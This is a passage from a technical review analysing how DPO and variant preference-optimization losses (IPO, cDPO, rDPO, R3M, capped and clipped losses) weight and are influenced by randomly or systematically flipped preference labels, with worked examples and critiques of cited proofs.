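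*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) gives more direct evidence for the early phase. It analyzes DPO while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. It proves that, with enough examples and good separation between the two kinds of examples in the model's internal representation, the error on new examples stays close to zero for flip rates up to just under one half. The result also holds for a squared loss and a hinge loss. This makes sense because each of these losses weights all pairs equally at first, so the correctly labeled majority outweighs the flipped pairs in this phase, regardless of how the weights change later.

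Im and Li then trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements expressing or rejecting particular attitudes. Accuracy stayed high at higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades," where the model separates the two kinds of statements well, than for "desire to remove safety precautions," where it separates them less well. They measured test accuracy, not the weights of clean and flipped training pairs.

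In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two small language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, on data with conflicting opinions, and tracked the margins of held-out test pairs. Margins rose when the chosen response expressed the most common opinion. When it expressed the least common one, they stayed negative and kept falling, so DPO's weight on such a pair would have been above 0.5 and rising. These labels correctly recorded minority opinions, but DPO would give the same weight to a flipped label with the same margin. Because the policy had not trained on these pairs, they also resemble flipped pairs that the policy has not yet reached in its first epoch.

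In the shared-margin model, every flipped pair has a lower margin than every clean one, but in real data the margins of the two groups overlap. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the margin to estimate whether a training pair is clean, flipped or a tie. Because early margins are unreliable, the method starts with a period of ordinary DPO, then compares each pair's margin with a running average. It corrects the pair's loss more strongly when the comparison more clearly indicates one of the three cases.

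In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tracked the weights of clean and flipped pairs over an epoch of training, also with 20 percent flips. The weights came from their own method, GAPO, which gives a pair less weight when a small, unfavorable change to the parameters sharply lowers its margin. The two groups separated gradually, and by the end of the epoch the average weight of flipped pairs was 16.9 percent below that of clean pairs. Flipped pairs made up 30 percent of the lowest-weighted fifth of the data and 17 percent of the highest-weighted fifth. These results support a slow and partial separation, but GAPO's weight is not DPO's, and it fell for flipped pairs, whereas DPO's should rise in theory. None of these experiments shows DPO's own weight for clean and flipped training pairs from the first step to memorization.

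Weak preferences are one reason for the overlap. Liang and colleagues calculate how close a DPO policy must be to its optimum to guarantee that a clean pair has a lower loss than a flipped one. If 30 percent of labels are flipped and 60 percent of annotators prefer the better response in each pair, the policy's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of the optimum. They conclude that the loss separates clean from mislabeled examples less well in preference learning than in image classification. When preferences are strong, the probabilities can be much further from the optimum, up to 36 points with 10 percent flips and 95 percent agreement.

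Some clean pairs are also hard to learn. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recorded when the margin of each of 300 test pairs rose above 0.4 and stayed there. The pairs reached this point in a similar order across 40 runs with four models and different samples of training data, so some pairs are consistently slow to learn. To test whether such pairs were mislabeled, they ranked a training set by loss, using models that had not trained on the pairs being ranked, and swapped the labels of the 40 percent with the highest loss. Training on these pairs still lowered performance after the swap.

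This makes it unlikely that most of the difficult pairs were flipped, but flips may still have been more common among them than elsewhere. If a quarter of the difficult pairs had been flipped, swapping all their labels would have corrected that quarter and corrupted the rest. Gao and colleagues also describe the dataset as high in quality, so it may have contained few flips. Still, a large weight late in training can belong to a correctly labeled pair that the policy has not learned.

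## From gradient weight to influence on the trained policy

The gradient weight of a flipped pair cannot exceed 1. This limits the pair's contribution to the gradient, but not how far the pair can move the trained policy. Training converges where the gradients from all pairs sum to zero. If the loss on the other pairs has low curvature near that point, a small additional gradient can shift it far.

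### What one extra label does

The example of the two answers about boiling an egg has n recorded comparisons and one parameter, the margin in favor of the fuller answer. We assume the fit has settled at the true margin t, where the gradients from the two groups of labels cancel.

One more label for the short answer adds a downward pull of σ(t). As the margin falls, the original labels begin to push back, and the curvature of the loss (its second derivative) determines how strongly. Each label contributes a curvature of σ(t)σ(−t), whichever answer it favors. To first order, the estimate moves by the extra pull divided by the total curvature:

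−σ(t) / (n · σ(t)σ(−t)) = −(1 + e^t) / n

One more label for the fuller answer moves it by

+σ(−t) / (n · σ(t)σ(−t)) = +(1 + e^(−t)) / n

The ratio of the two effects is e^t, the same as the weight ratio, because both pulls meet the same curvature. The sizes of the effects, however, behave quite differently from the weights. For n = 1,000:

| True margin t | Weight of a contradicting label | Curvature per label | Shift from one contradicting label | Shift from one agreeing label |
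|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.002 | +0.002 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | −0.056 | +0.001 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | −0.40 | +0.001 |

Between t = 2 and t = 4, the weight of a contradicting label rises by only 11 percent, but its effect grows more than sixfold, almost entirely because the curvature falls. There is a simple way to see why. At t = 2, about 119 of the 1,000 labels favor the short answer, and one more moves the margin by about 1/119. At t = 4 only 18 do, so one more moves it by about 1/18. (At t = 6 the first-order formula overshoots, and the exact shift is −0.34.)

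The effect is unbounded only when measured on the margin. The fitted probability falls by about σ(t)/n, which is never more than 1/n. DPO's policy depends on the margin divided by β, so at t = 4 and β = 0.1 the extra label would cut the odds of the fuller answer against the short one by about 40 percent. This cut would not be noticeable, because a policy with that margin has already raised those odds to e^40 times their value under the reference.

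A small shift matters more when two candidates are nearly tied. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. They estimated each vote's influence to first order, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which language model ranked first. Both votes recorded losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, then in second place, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. An AI judge found both votes atypical, but nobody established that they were mistakes.

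A model's score on the leaderboard gets its curvature from all of its matches, including close ones, so an upset has at most twice the gradient weight of a vote between equals, though still many times the weight of an expected win. The ranking on MT-bench, where expert annotators judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was less fragile. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

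### The influence function for DPO

A language model has billions of parameters rather than one, but the calculation has the same form. Fujisawa and colleagues mix a small share ε of flipped pairs into clean data and differentiate the fitted parameters with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is the influence function:

influence = H⁻¹ · β · E[σ(−m) · (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))]

The average E runs over flipped pairs only, because the gradients of the clean pairs already cancel at the clean optimum. H, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the clean loss, replaces the curvature. For the egg answers, the formula gives −(e^t − e^(−t)). The e^(−t) term appears because random flips also turn some votes for the short answer into votes for the fuller one. At t = 2, a flip rate of 1 percent lowers the margin by about 0.07.

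Fujisawa and colleagues then consider the limit in which the policy becomes certain of the true order in the flipped pairs, and conclude that DPO's influence does not fall to zero. Their printed proof does not establish this, because it only bounds the influence from above, and a quantity with a positive upper bound can still tend to zero. They assume that the norm of ∇log π is at most C, note that the weight tends to 1, and derive the upper bound 2C/L′, where L′ is a lower bound on the curvature.

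Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which needs two conditions. First, the curvature must stay finite so that it cannot completely offset the pull, and the paper's smoothness assumptions ensure this. Second, the average of the weighted direction vectors over the flipped pairs must not approach zero. None of the stated assumptions guarantees this, since the vectors could cancel one another or each become very short, but in ordinary cases they probably do neither. If a policy has a separate score for every response, a pair's direction vector always has length √2. If pairs share a component that distinguishes better answers from worse ones, that component points the same way in all flipped pairs and does not cancel. The conclusion is therefore sound for typical policies, but the proof needs the second condition as an extra assumption.

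The upper bound can fail too. In the egg example, the curvature falls toward zero as t grows, so no positive L′ exists and the influence grows like e^t. Fujisawa and colleagues list DPO's influence as bounded, which is correct only if other pairs keep the curvature away from zero as the policy becomes certain about the flipped ones. Large networks also tend to have directions in which the loss is flat, so H has no inverse, and real runs stop before the optimum. The formula is therefore better for identifying which factors matter than for predicting the damage in a particular run.

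Zhu and colleagues look at how flips change the gradient rather than the final parameters. If a pair has probability η of being swapped, the expected gradient changes by η times the difference between the swapped pair's gradient and the original's. For DPO this difference is ∇m, because the original pair's gradient is −σ(−m)∇m, the swapped pair's is σ(m)∇m, and the weights σ(−m) and σ(m) add up to 1.

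The total weight of a label swap does not depend on the margin. At a margin of 0, swapping a pair's labels removes a correct gradient weight of 0.5 and adds a wrong one of 0.5. At a margin of 4, it removes 0.02 and adds 0.98. The total is 1 in both cases, so the damage to the gradient is the same, apart from any change in the direction vector. That damage has a larger effect late in training because less clean gradient and less curvature remain to oppose it.

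### With unlimited data, random flips usually keep the order

None of this means that random flips will reverse what the policy learns. According to the result from Liang and colleagues mentioned earlier, they only pull DPO's optimal prediction toward one half. If a fraction p of annotators prefer a response and the flip rate ε is below one half, that prediction is

p + ε(1 − 2p)

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.74, so the policy becomes less confident but still favors the right response. The first-order influence can be very large at a high margin, but as the margin falls, the curvature increases and the agreeing labels regain their weight, so the policy never comes to favor the wrong response.

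The loss of confidence can still matter, because the policy's ranking of the two responses also depends on the reference model. In the same example, the optimal margin falls from 2.2 to 1.05, so at β = 0.1 the two log-ratios differ by 10.5 instead of 22. If the reference model's log-probability is 15 higher for the worse response, training on clean labels would make the better response more likely, but training with the flipped labels leaves the worse one more likely.

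Liang and colleagues' formula also requires that each pair can have its own margin. If a prompt has more than two responses, even a perfectly flexible policy cannot always meet this requirement, because the margins for two pairs that share a response determine the margin for a third. Suppose four responses P, Q, R and S have true rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 5, and annotators compare P with Q, Q with R, and P with S. Without flips, DPO recovers all four rewards. With 20 percent random flips, each fitted difference of 2 shrinks to 0.99, and the difference of 5 shrinks to 1.36. The fitted reward for R is then 1.97 above P's, while the reward for S is only 1.36 above P's, so R ranks above S even though S is the best response.

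Random flips have reversed the order of R and S, even with unlimited data and a flip rate well below one half. Flips compress large differences more than small ones, so S loses more from its single large step than R does from its two smaller ones. Enough direct comparisons of R and S would correct the order, and datasets with a single pair per prompt avoid the problem.

### When pairs have to share parameters

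Fitting a policy with limited flexibility requires compromises between pairs, which can reverse a preference order even when every label is right. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that among the rewards the policy can express, DPO picks those whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones. Pairs that appear more often in the data count more in this comparison.

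In one example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, and increasing it raises the first response's score and lowers the second's by the same amount. If almost all comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO increases the parameter to fit them, which pushes the second response, the best of the three, below the first. The trained policy then has a lower average reward than the reference policy.

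Random flips can cause a limited model to make a reversal that it would have avoided with clean labels. Long and Servedio (2009) gave the classic result in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simple rules. Their theorem covers every loss that is convex and smooth, never rises with the margin, slopes downward at zero and tends to zero at large margins. DPO's logistic loss meets all these conditions. For any such loss and any flip rate above zero and below one half, there are four examples that a linear classifier can get entirely right, but the classifier that minimizes the loss under random flips gets two of them wrong.

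The construction carries over directly to preference pairs if the margin is a weighted sum of differences between the two responses' features. Suppose the features are accuracy and length, and the more accurate response is always better. One example is a clear case, with an accuracy difference of 1 and equal lengths. The second, which Long and Servedio call the puller, has a small accuracy difference γ and a length difference of 5γ. The other two are identical "penalizers," where the better response is more accurate by γ but also shorter by γ. For the logistic loss with 10 percent flips and γ = 0.02, the best fit gives accuracy a weight of about 2.5 and length a weight of about 9.3:

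| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Accuracy difference | Length difference | Fitted probability of the true order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Puller | 1/4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Penalizer | 1/2 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.47 |

With clean labels, the weight on accuracy could keep growing until the model ranked every pair correctly. Flipped labels among the clear cases limit that growth, because at a margin of 2.5 each flipped clear case has about twelve times the gradient weight of a clean one. But an accuracy weight of 2.5 gives the other pairs a margin of only 0.05, so their gradient weights stay large. Raising the weight on length fits some of these pairs better without disturbing the clear cases. The length difference in those pairs is large enough to outweigh the two that a higher length weight fits worse, and the fitted model prefers the wrong response in half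 of the pairs.

This failure can occur without DPO's extra weight on strongly contradicted pairs. The theorem also covers the loss used by the boosting algorithm MadaBoost, which gives every example with a negative margin the same weight. It is enough that clean pairs lose weight as their margins grow while flipped pairs keep theirs. Long and Servedio also ran boosting on 100 artificial datasets with 10 percent of the labels flipped. The average training error was 33 percent with an exponential loss, 30 percent with the logistic loss and 27 percent with MadaBoost's, so responding less strongly to contradicted examples reduced the error only slightly.

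If every pair had the same weight at all margins, random flips would shorten the average gradient without changing its direction, so in that sense the fit would be immune to them. But Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, construct another small set of examples that a linear classifier can get entirely right. Minimizing a constant-weight loss on this set, with a limit on the size of the coefficients, produces a classifier that gets half of it wrong even with no flipped labels, because examples the classifier already gets right still have as much weight as those it gets wrong.

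Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the linear classifier rather than the loss. The accuracy and length example supports this, because a model that could choose each pair's margin separately would give the true order a probability of 0.90 for every pair. A language model is far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features. But a policy trained on each pair only once can do little to fit pairs separately, and it has to rank responses to new prompts using features they share with the training data. How close real DPO runs come to the linear case is an open question.

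The length of training also matters. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero first moves them in proportion to the average feature differences, which here favor accuracy by a wide margin. After one small step, the model ranks all the pairs correctly. It misranks the penalizers only once the weight on length overtakes the weight on accuracy, long after the weight on accuracy has leveled off. Long and Servedio's proof that early stopping fails applies to boosting that adjusts one coordinate at a time on a rotated version of the data. Rotation makes no difference to gradient descent, so a short run would still rank every pair correctly.

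### Flips that depend on the responses

Annotators' mistakes usually depend on what they are reading. For example, someone in a hurry might overlook the merits of a long answer more often than those of a short one. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, pairs with a higher flip probability contribute more to the change in the gradient, which turns the gradient away from whatever those pairs have in common.

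Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 60 percent of pairs, and annotators mislabel 30 percent of those pairs but none of the others. Then 18 percent of all labels are flipped, and the longer answer wins in only 42 percent of the labels. A model that could judge answers only by length would learn to prefer shorter ones. If the same number of flips had been spread at random across all pairs, the longer answer would have won in 56 percent of the labels, and the model would have learned the right preference. The gradient weight does not cause this reversal, since any loss that weights all pairs equally at the start takes its first step toward preferring shorter answers.

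A fully flexible policy with unlimited data would still rank these pairs correctly, because none of them has a flip probability above one half. But a dataset with an overall flip rate of 10 percent can include a group of pairs whose labels are mostly flipped, and the policy would learn the wrong order for that group.

Luo and colleagues prove that their method, which estimates each label's reliability, can recover the true preferences in a linear model even if label flips depend on the features. The proof requires true reward differences that grow with dataset size and an initial fit that points in the right direction. Their method takes its initial fit from ordinary DPO, and in the example about length that fit would point the wrong way. The method cannot detect the error from the labels, because its objective has the same value if every label and every reliability estimate is reversed.

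### Finite data

Liang and colleagues' result concerns the share of labels that favor each response, but most pairs have only one label. When p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, a single label goes against the majority's preference 26 percent of the time. A policy that memorized every label would therefore rank 26 percent of its training pairs wrongly, however large the dataset. Taking a majority vote of three labels per pair would reduce this to 17 percent, and a vote of five would reduce it to 11 percent.

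A developer also cannot find and remove every wrong label before training. Luo and colleagues show that, with one label per pair, identifying all the flipped pairs requires true reward differences on the order of log n, even for someone who knows those differences. For a dataset of 60,000 pairs, log n is about 11, and at that difference roughly one annotator in 60,000 would prefer the worse response.

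The policy therefore has to pool evidence across pairs, and Im and Li work out when this succeeds. In their model, the training examples form two clusters in the network's internal representation, one for each correct response. Each response is a single token, labels are flipped at random, and the proof covers only the network's last layer. On average, flips multiply the gradient's length by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate, without changing its direction. The random error from a finite sample doesn't shrink with it, so the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 2.8 times as many examples at a flip rate of 20 percent as with clean labels, and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

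The formal conditions are much stricter than this summary suggests. The centers of the two clusters must be nearly opposite, more than 156 degrees apart. Another condition ties the permitted angle to the number of examples, and together the two conditions require more than 26 billion examples. Training must also be so short that no margin exceeds about 0.01, which keeps every DPO gradient weight between 0.497 and 0.503. The guarantee therefore stops applying long before flipped pairs could get noticeably more weight than correctly labeled ones.

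The general pattern appears to hold well outside these limits. In Im and Li's simulations with 200 to 2,000 examples, training tolerated more flips when the data were tightly clustered, as the theory predicts. They also compared three Llama models on the same two sets of statements. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model separated the clusters most widely and was the most robust to flips, while the 3-billion-parameter model separated them least and was the least robust.

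## Capping or shifting the weight

A standard defense against outliers is to limit the influence of any single example. DPO's weight is already limited to 1, but flipped pairs still come to outweigh clean ones because the weight of clean pairs falls toward zero.

In the one-pair model of the egg answers, with unanimous annotators and 10 percent of labels flipped, training stops only when a flipped pair has 9 times the weight of a correctly labeled one. This is true of any weight that depends only on the margin. Choosing a different weight of this kind therefore doesn't change the ratio, but it can change how large the margin gets before training stops and whether training stops at all.

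### IPO: a weight with no limit

Identity preference optimization (IPO), a 2023 variant of DPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which Chowdhury and colleagues write as (m − ½)². Its derivative is −(1 − 2m), so the gradient weight is 1 − 2m. The weight is 1 at the start of training and zero at the target margin of ½. Beyond the target it is negative, so training lowers the margin. When the policy contradicts the label, m is negative and the weight grows linearly as m falls. It reaches 3 at m = −1 and 9 at m = −4, while DPO's weight at m = −4 is only 0.98.

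Fujisawa and colleagues accordingly list IPO's influence function as unbounded. But their table puts the log-ratio difference in IPO's loss inside a logistic function, which would make the weight approach zero when the difference is very large in either direction. Their conclusion therefore fits only the squared loss as Chowdhury and colleagues give it.

In the one-pair model, the missing limit makes no difference. The net pull is

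(1 − ε)(1 − 2M) − ε(1 + 2M) = 1 − 2ε − 2M

With 10 percent flips, M settles at 0.4, where a clean pair has a weight of 0.2 and a flipped pair has a weight of 1.8. The flipped pair's weight is then 1.8 times its starting value, exactly as under DPO. IPO is more vulnerable to flipped pairs when pairs share parameters but differ in the size of their features. If one flipped pair has the same kind of feature difference as the others but ten times as large, its margin is −4 when the typical margin size is 0.4, and its weight is nine times its starting value.

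### A cap below 1

Suppose that a loss limits the weight to a value τ below 1:

weight = min(σ(−m), τ)

With τ = 0.5, nothing changes for pairs with a positive margin, and every contradicted pair keeps its first-step weight of 0.5. With 10 percent flips, DPO would stop at M = 2.2, where a clean pair has a weight of 0.1 and a flipped pair has 0.9. Lowering the flipped pair's weight to 0.5 leaves a net pull of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the margin keeps growing. It stops when the clean weight falls to a ninth of 0.5, or 0.056, at M = log 17 ≈ 2.8.

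| Cap τ | Weight of a clean pair at M = 2.2 | Weight of a flipped pair at M = 2.2 | Weight ratio | Margin where training stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 4.5 |

Once a flipped pair has reached the cap τ and the clean pair is below it, the ratio of the flipped pair's weight to the clean pair's is τ/σ(−M) = τ(1 + e^M). A cap therefore lowers the ratio by a roughly constant factor, but the ratio still grows exponentially with M. Likewise, with n labels and a large margin, one extra contradicting label shifts the fitted margin by about τe^M/n, compared with e^M/n under DPO, because the cap reduces the label's gradient but leaves the curvature low.

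Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, arrived at the same cap from a model of the annotator. Their method, R3M, gives every comparison its own shift δ, which is added to the reward difference to account for a mistake or bias. Most comparisons should need no shift, so the method charges a price λ, between 0 and 1, for each unit of it (an L1 penalty). In the DPO version, the loss for one pair is

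−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

Training alternates between finding the best δ for the current policy and updating the policy with δ fixed. A small increase in δ lowers the first term at the rate σ(−(m + δ)) and raises the second at the rate λ. If σ(−m) is at most λ, no shift is worth its price and δ stays at zero. Otherwise δ grows until the two rates are equal, which gives

δ = log(1/λ − 1) − m

The gradient weight for the policy is σ(−(m + δ)). This equals σ(−m) for an unshifted pair and λ for a shifted one, so it is the same as the capped weight with τ = λ. For example, with λ = 0.5, a flipped pair at m = −2.2 gets a shift of 2.2, which brings its shifted margin to zero and its weight to 0.5.

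A pair keeps a gradient weight of λ no matter how strongly the policy contradicts its label. Luo and colleagues criticize R3M's penalty for biasing the estimates, and this remaining weight is one form of that bias.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the fitted rewards is at most a constant times (s + k)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, k the number of reward values to estimate and n the number of comparisons. Luo and colleagues point out that the error disappears in large datasets only if the share of wrong labels also shrinks to zero, which doesn't happen when labels are flipped at a fixed rate.

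The theorem also provides no evidence for the cap. It sets λ to 1/n in an objective that averages the log-likelihood over n pairs but sums their penalties. Multiplying the objective by n makes the penalty 1 per unit of shift for each pair. A shift raises a pair's log-likelihood by at most σ(−m) per unit, which is always below 1, so every fitted δ is zero. The estimator in the theorem is therefore ordinary maximum likelihood with no cap.

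Bukharin and colleagues used smaller penalties in their experiments. They report a "sparsity rate", apparently the share of pairs with a positive shift, of 1.2 percent for a dialogue dataset and 10.8 percent for a dataset of Reddit summaries, and conclude that both datasets contain noisy preferences. The language model Claude 3 agreed with the human label less often on pairs with a positive shift than on the others, so the shifts carry some information about label quality. But the share of pairs with a positive shift is a poor estimate of the flip rate. A pair gets a positive shift whenever its margin is below log(1/λ − 1), so the share depends on λ and on how far training has moved the margins. It also includes correctly recorded minority choices.

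### Softening the largest losses

Winsorizing is a statistical technique that replaces extreme values with a cutoff value instead of discarding them. *CompassDPO* (2026), first released as wDPO, applies a soft, adaptive version to the pairs with the highest losses.

Softening a loss has a different effect from capping its weight. If a function f replaces the loss L with f(L), the chain rule multiplies the gradient weight by the slope of f:

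weight = f′(L) · σ(−m)

A hard cutoff gives f a slope of zero above the cutoff, so pairs with larger losses drop out of the gradient. A soft cutoff leaves some slope. Suppose f rises only half as fast for losses above 1. At M = 2.2, a flipped pair has an original loss of 2.3, and its weight falls from 0.9 to 0.45, close to what capping the weight at 0.5 would give. If f instead flattens gradually, as a logarithm does, the weight shrinks back toward zero as disagreement becomes extreme.

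*CompassDPO* aims to reduce the dominance of high-loss pairs while keeping useful gradients from hard examples, so it needs a softened loss that still has some slope. But softening also reduces the gradient weight of correctly labeled pairs that the policy has not yet learned.

### Gradient clipping

Most training code for language models clips gradients. It averages the gradients of all the pairs in a batch and, if the average is longer than a threshold, scales it down to that length. This prevents sudden large steps, but it multiplies the gradient of every pair in the batch by the same factor, so their relative weights don't change.

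Clipping can still change how much different batches contribute. Consider batches of ten records from the egg example at M = 2.2, with 10 percent flips and DPO's weights. A batch with k flipped records has a net pull of

(10 − k) × 0.1 − k × 0.9 = 1 − k

These pulls average out to zero. Suppose clipping limits the net pull to 1 in either direction. This affects only batches with three or more flipped records, about 7 percent of the total. The average pull rises from zero to 0.0085 per record, about a fifth of the 0.04 that a cap at 0.5 produces. With the same threshold on the average gradient, larger batches would benefit even less, because their share of flipped records varies less.

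Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, studied a version of clipping that looks more promising. They show that with one example per batch and a linear classifier, clipping is equivalent to changing the loss. If all feature vectors also have the same length, the change only limits the derivative of the loss. The logistic loss then stays the same at high margins but continues as a straight line below a certain margin. They call this a Huberised loss, after a similar loss for regression. R3M's cap produces exactly this loss.

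Menon and colleagues prove that, for any threshold, there is a dataset that a linear classifier can classify perfectly, but on which the best classifier under the Huberised loss does no better than guessing once labels flip at random. The proof uses Long and Servedio's construction, which still works because the Huberised loss is convex. The theorem concerns clipping inside the loss, which matches standard clipping only in their special case. Their broader conclusion that standard clipping does not generally protect against label noise is plausible for larger batches, since batch clipping limits individual examples even less.

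In the earlier example with accuracy and length as features, a cap makes the result worse. In the misranked half of the pairs, the fitted probability of the true order falls from 0.47 to 0.46 with a cap of 0.5 and to 0.38 with a cap of 0.1. The cap reduces the influence of clear cases with flipped labels, as intended, so the weight on accuracy grows from 2.5 to 3.3 with a cap of 0.5 and to 5.0 with a cap of 0.1. But the weight on length grows by more, from 9.3 to 11.1 and 29.2 respectively.

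Menon and colleagues recommend instead clipping the derivative of −log p with respect to the predicted probability p. When p is close to zero, it barely changes with the margin, so the gradient weight of a strongly contradicted example falls back toward zero. They prove that, under this loss, the classifier that is best on clean data has an excess loss on noisy data below some constant. This guarantee is weak, because any loss with a finite maximum satisfies it for a large enough constant, and it doesn't limit how many errors a classifier trained on the noisy data makes.

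A fixed threshold also suits only part of a training run. In *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that the gradients of clean and mislabeled images change as a classifier learns. Their method fits two bell curves to the losses, treats the one with the lower average as clean, and uses both to estimate the ratio of mislabeled to clean gradients. It then resets the threshold at every step to keep that ratio near a chosen value. Like Menon and colleagues' recommended version, it clips the gradient with respect to the predicted probability. On CIFAR-10 with errors that depended on the image, accuracy was 78.3 percent, compared with 44.2 percent for a fixed threshold. When half of the labels were wrong at random, accuracy was 85.2 percent, compared with 84.6 percent for a fixed threshold.

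A cap on DPO's weight would need similar adjustment. To keep a flipped pair's weight at twice a clean pair's, the cap would have to fall from 0.2 at M = 2.2 to 0.036 at M = 4. In the one-pair model with 10 percent flips, any weight ratio held below 9 would keep the clean records' total gradient larger than the flipped records' at every margin, so the margin would keep growing. Setting the cap this way requires using losses to estimate which pairs are flipped, and Liang and colleagues found that losses separate clean from mislabeled examples less well for preferences than for images.

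### Subtracting or adding a constant

Two other methods shift the whole weight curve. Both use an estimate of the flip rate ε to combine a pair's loss with the loss it would have if its labels were swapped. If the DPO loss at margin m is L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), the swapped loss is L(−m) = L(m) + m, so either combination is the DPO loss plus a multiple of the margin.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths the labels by giving the recorded order a weight of 1 − ε and the opposite order a weight of ε:

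(1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m) = L(m) + εm

Differentiating the right side gives a gradient weight of σ(−m) − ε.

Robust DPO (rDPO), the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the swapped loss and rescales the result:

[(1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

Its gradient weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

At a flip rate of 10 percent, cDPO subtracts 0.1 from every weight and rDPO adds 0.125. Each method shifts clean and flipped pairs by the same constant, so the difference between their weights remains σ(M) − σ(−M), as in DPO, and flipped pairs still get more weight whenever M is above zero. As the model disagrees more strongly with a pair's label, the weight approaches 0.9 for cDPO and 1.125 for rDPO.

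The last three columns of the table below show where the margin settles for different true reward differences. They again include Bradley-Terry disagreement among annotators and keep the flip rate at 10 percent.

| Loss | Clean weight at M = 2 | Flipped weight at M = 2 | Weight ratio | True difference 1 | True difference 2 | True difference 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 |
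| DPO with a cap of 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 4.2 | 1.21 | 1.98 | 2.67 |
| cDPO | 0.02 | 0.78 | 41 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| rDPO | 0.24 | 1.01 | 4.1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

cDPO raises the weight ratio because subtracting 0.1 removes most of a small weight and little of a large one. Beyond M = 2.2, clean pairs have a negative weight and pull their own margins down. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (2020) describes smoothing as equivalent to adding random label noise, and the one-pair model agrees. With unanimous annotators and 10 percent flips, cDPO stops at the same margin as DPO with 18 percent flips, about 1.5. What cDPO does offer is a limit on confidence in any single label, right or wrong. A policy that fits pairs one by one would raise the margin of a memorized flipped pair to 2.2 and no further.

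rDPO recovers every true difference because its constant restores the average gradient. With unanimous annotators, the net pull under DPO is σ(−M) − ε, and clean labels would give σ(−M). A constant c added to every weight contributes (1 − ε)c upward through the clean pairs and εc downward through the flipped ones, for a net gain of (1 − 2ε)c. With c = ε/(1 − 2ε), that gain is exactly ε, the amount that was missing. The same correction works when annotators disagree. A cap of 0.5 corrects only part of the bias when the true difference is 4 and overshoots when it is 1.

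This also means rDPO doesn't have to make any flipped pair less harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that on flipped pairs, it updates more aggressively in the wrong direction than DPO and cDPO do. They argue that it still moves faster in the right direction on average, since fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

The stronger updates make the gradient noisier. Swapping a pair's labels changes its pull on the margin by 1 under DPO, but by 1/(1 − 2ε) under rDPO, which is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10 percent and 5 at 40 percent. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels. Im and Li's result depends on the same factor. At a flip rate of 40 percent, rDPO's constant is 2, so the weight is nearly constant, always between 2 and 3.

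The correction works on average over many labels, but most preference pairs have only one. If the policy fits such a pair separately, no opposite label balances the constant, so the rDPO loss keeps falling as the pair's margin grows. A flipped pair then keeps a weight of at least 0.125 even after the policy has memorized it. Under DPO, its weight would fall toward zero. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by limiting the size of the parameters.

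The theory also assumes that the flip rate is known, although in practice a developer would choose it by cross-validation. Setting it too high overcorrects. If 10 percent of labels are flipped and the developer assumes 15 percent, a true difference of 2 becomes a margin of 2.7, and a true difference of 4 makes the margin grow without limit.

Some methods vary the constant across pairs. *CompassDPO* softens large losses and also mixes losses for a limited number of pairs whose updates conflict with the preference direction the policy is learning. If the mixed-in loss is that of the swapped labels, a mixing share *a* lowers the pair's weight to σ(−m) − *a*. With *a* = 0.5, a flipped pair at M = 2.2 would have a weight of 0.4, while clean pairs outside the mix would keep their weight of 0.1. Like PLC-DPO, the method relies on the margins only after a warm-up period.

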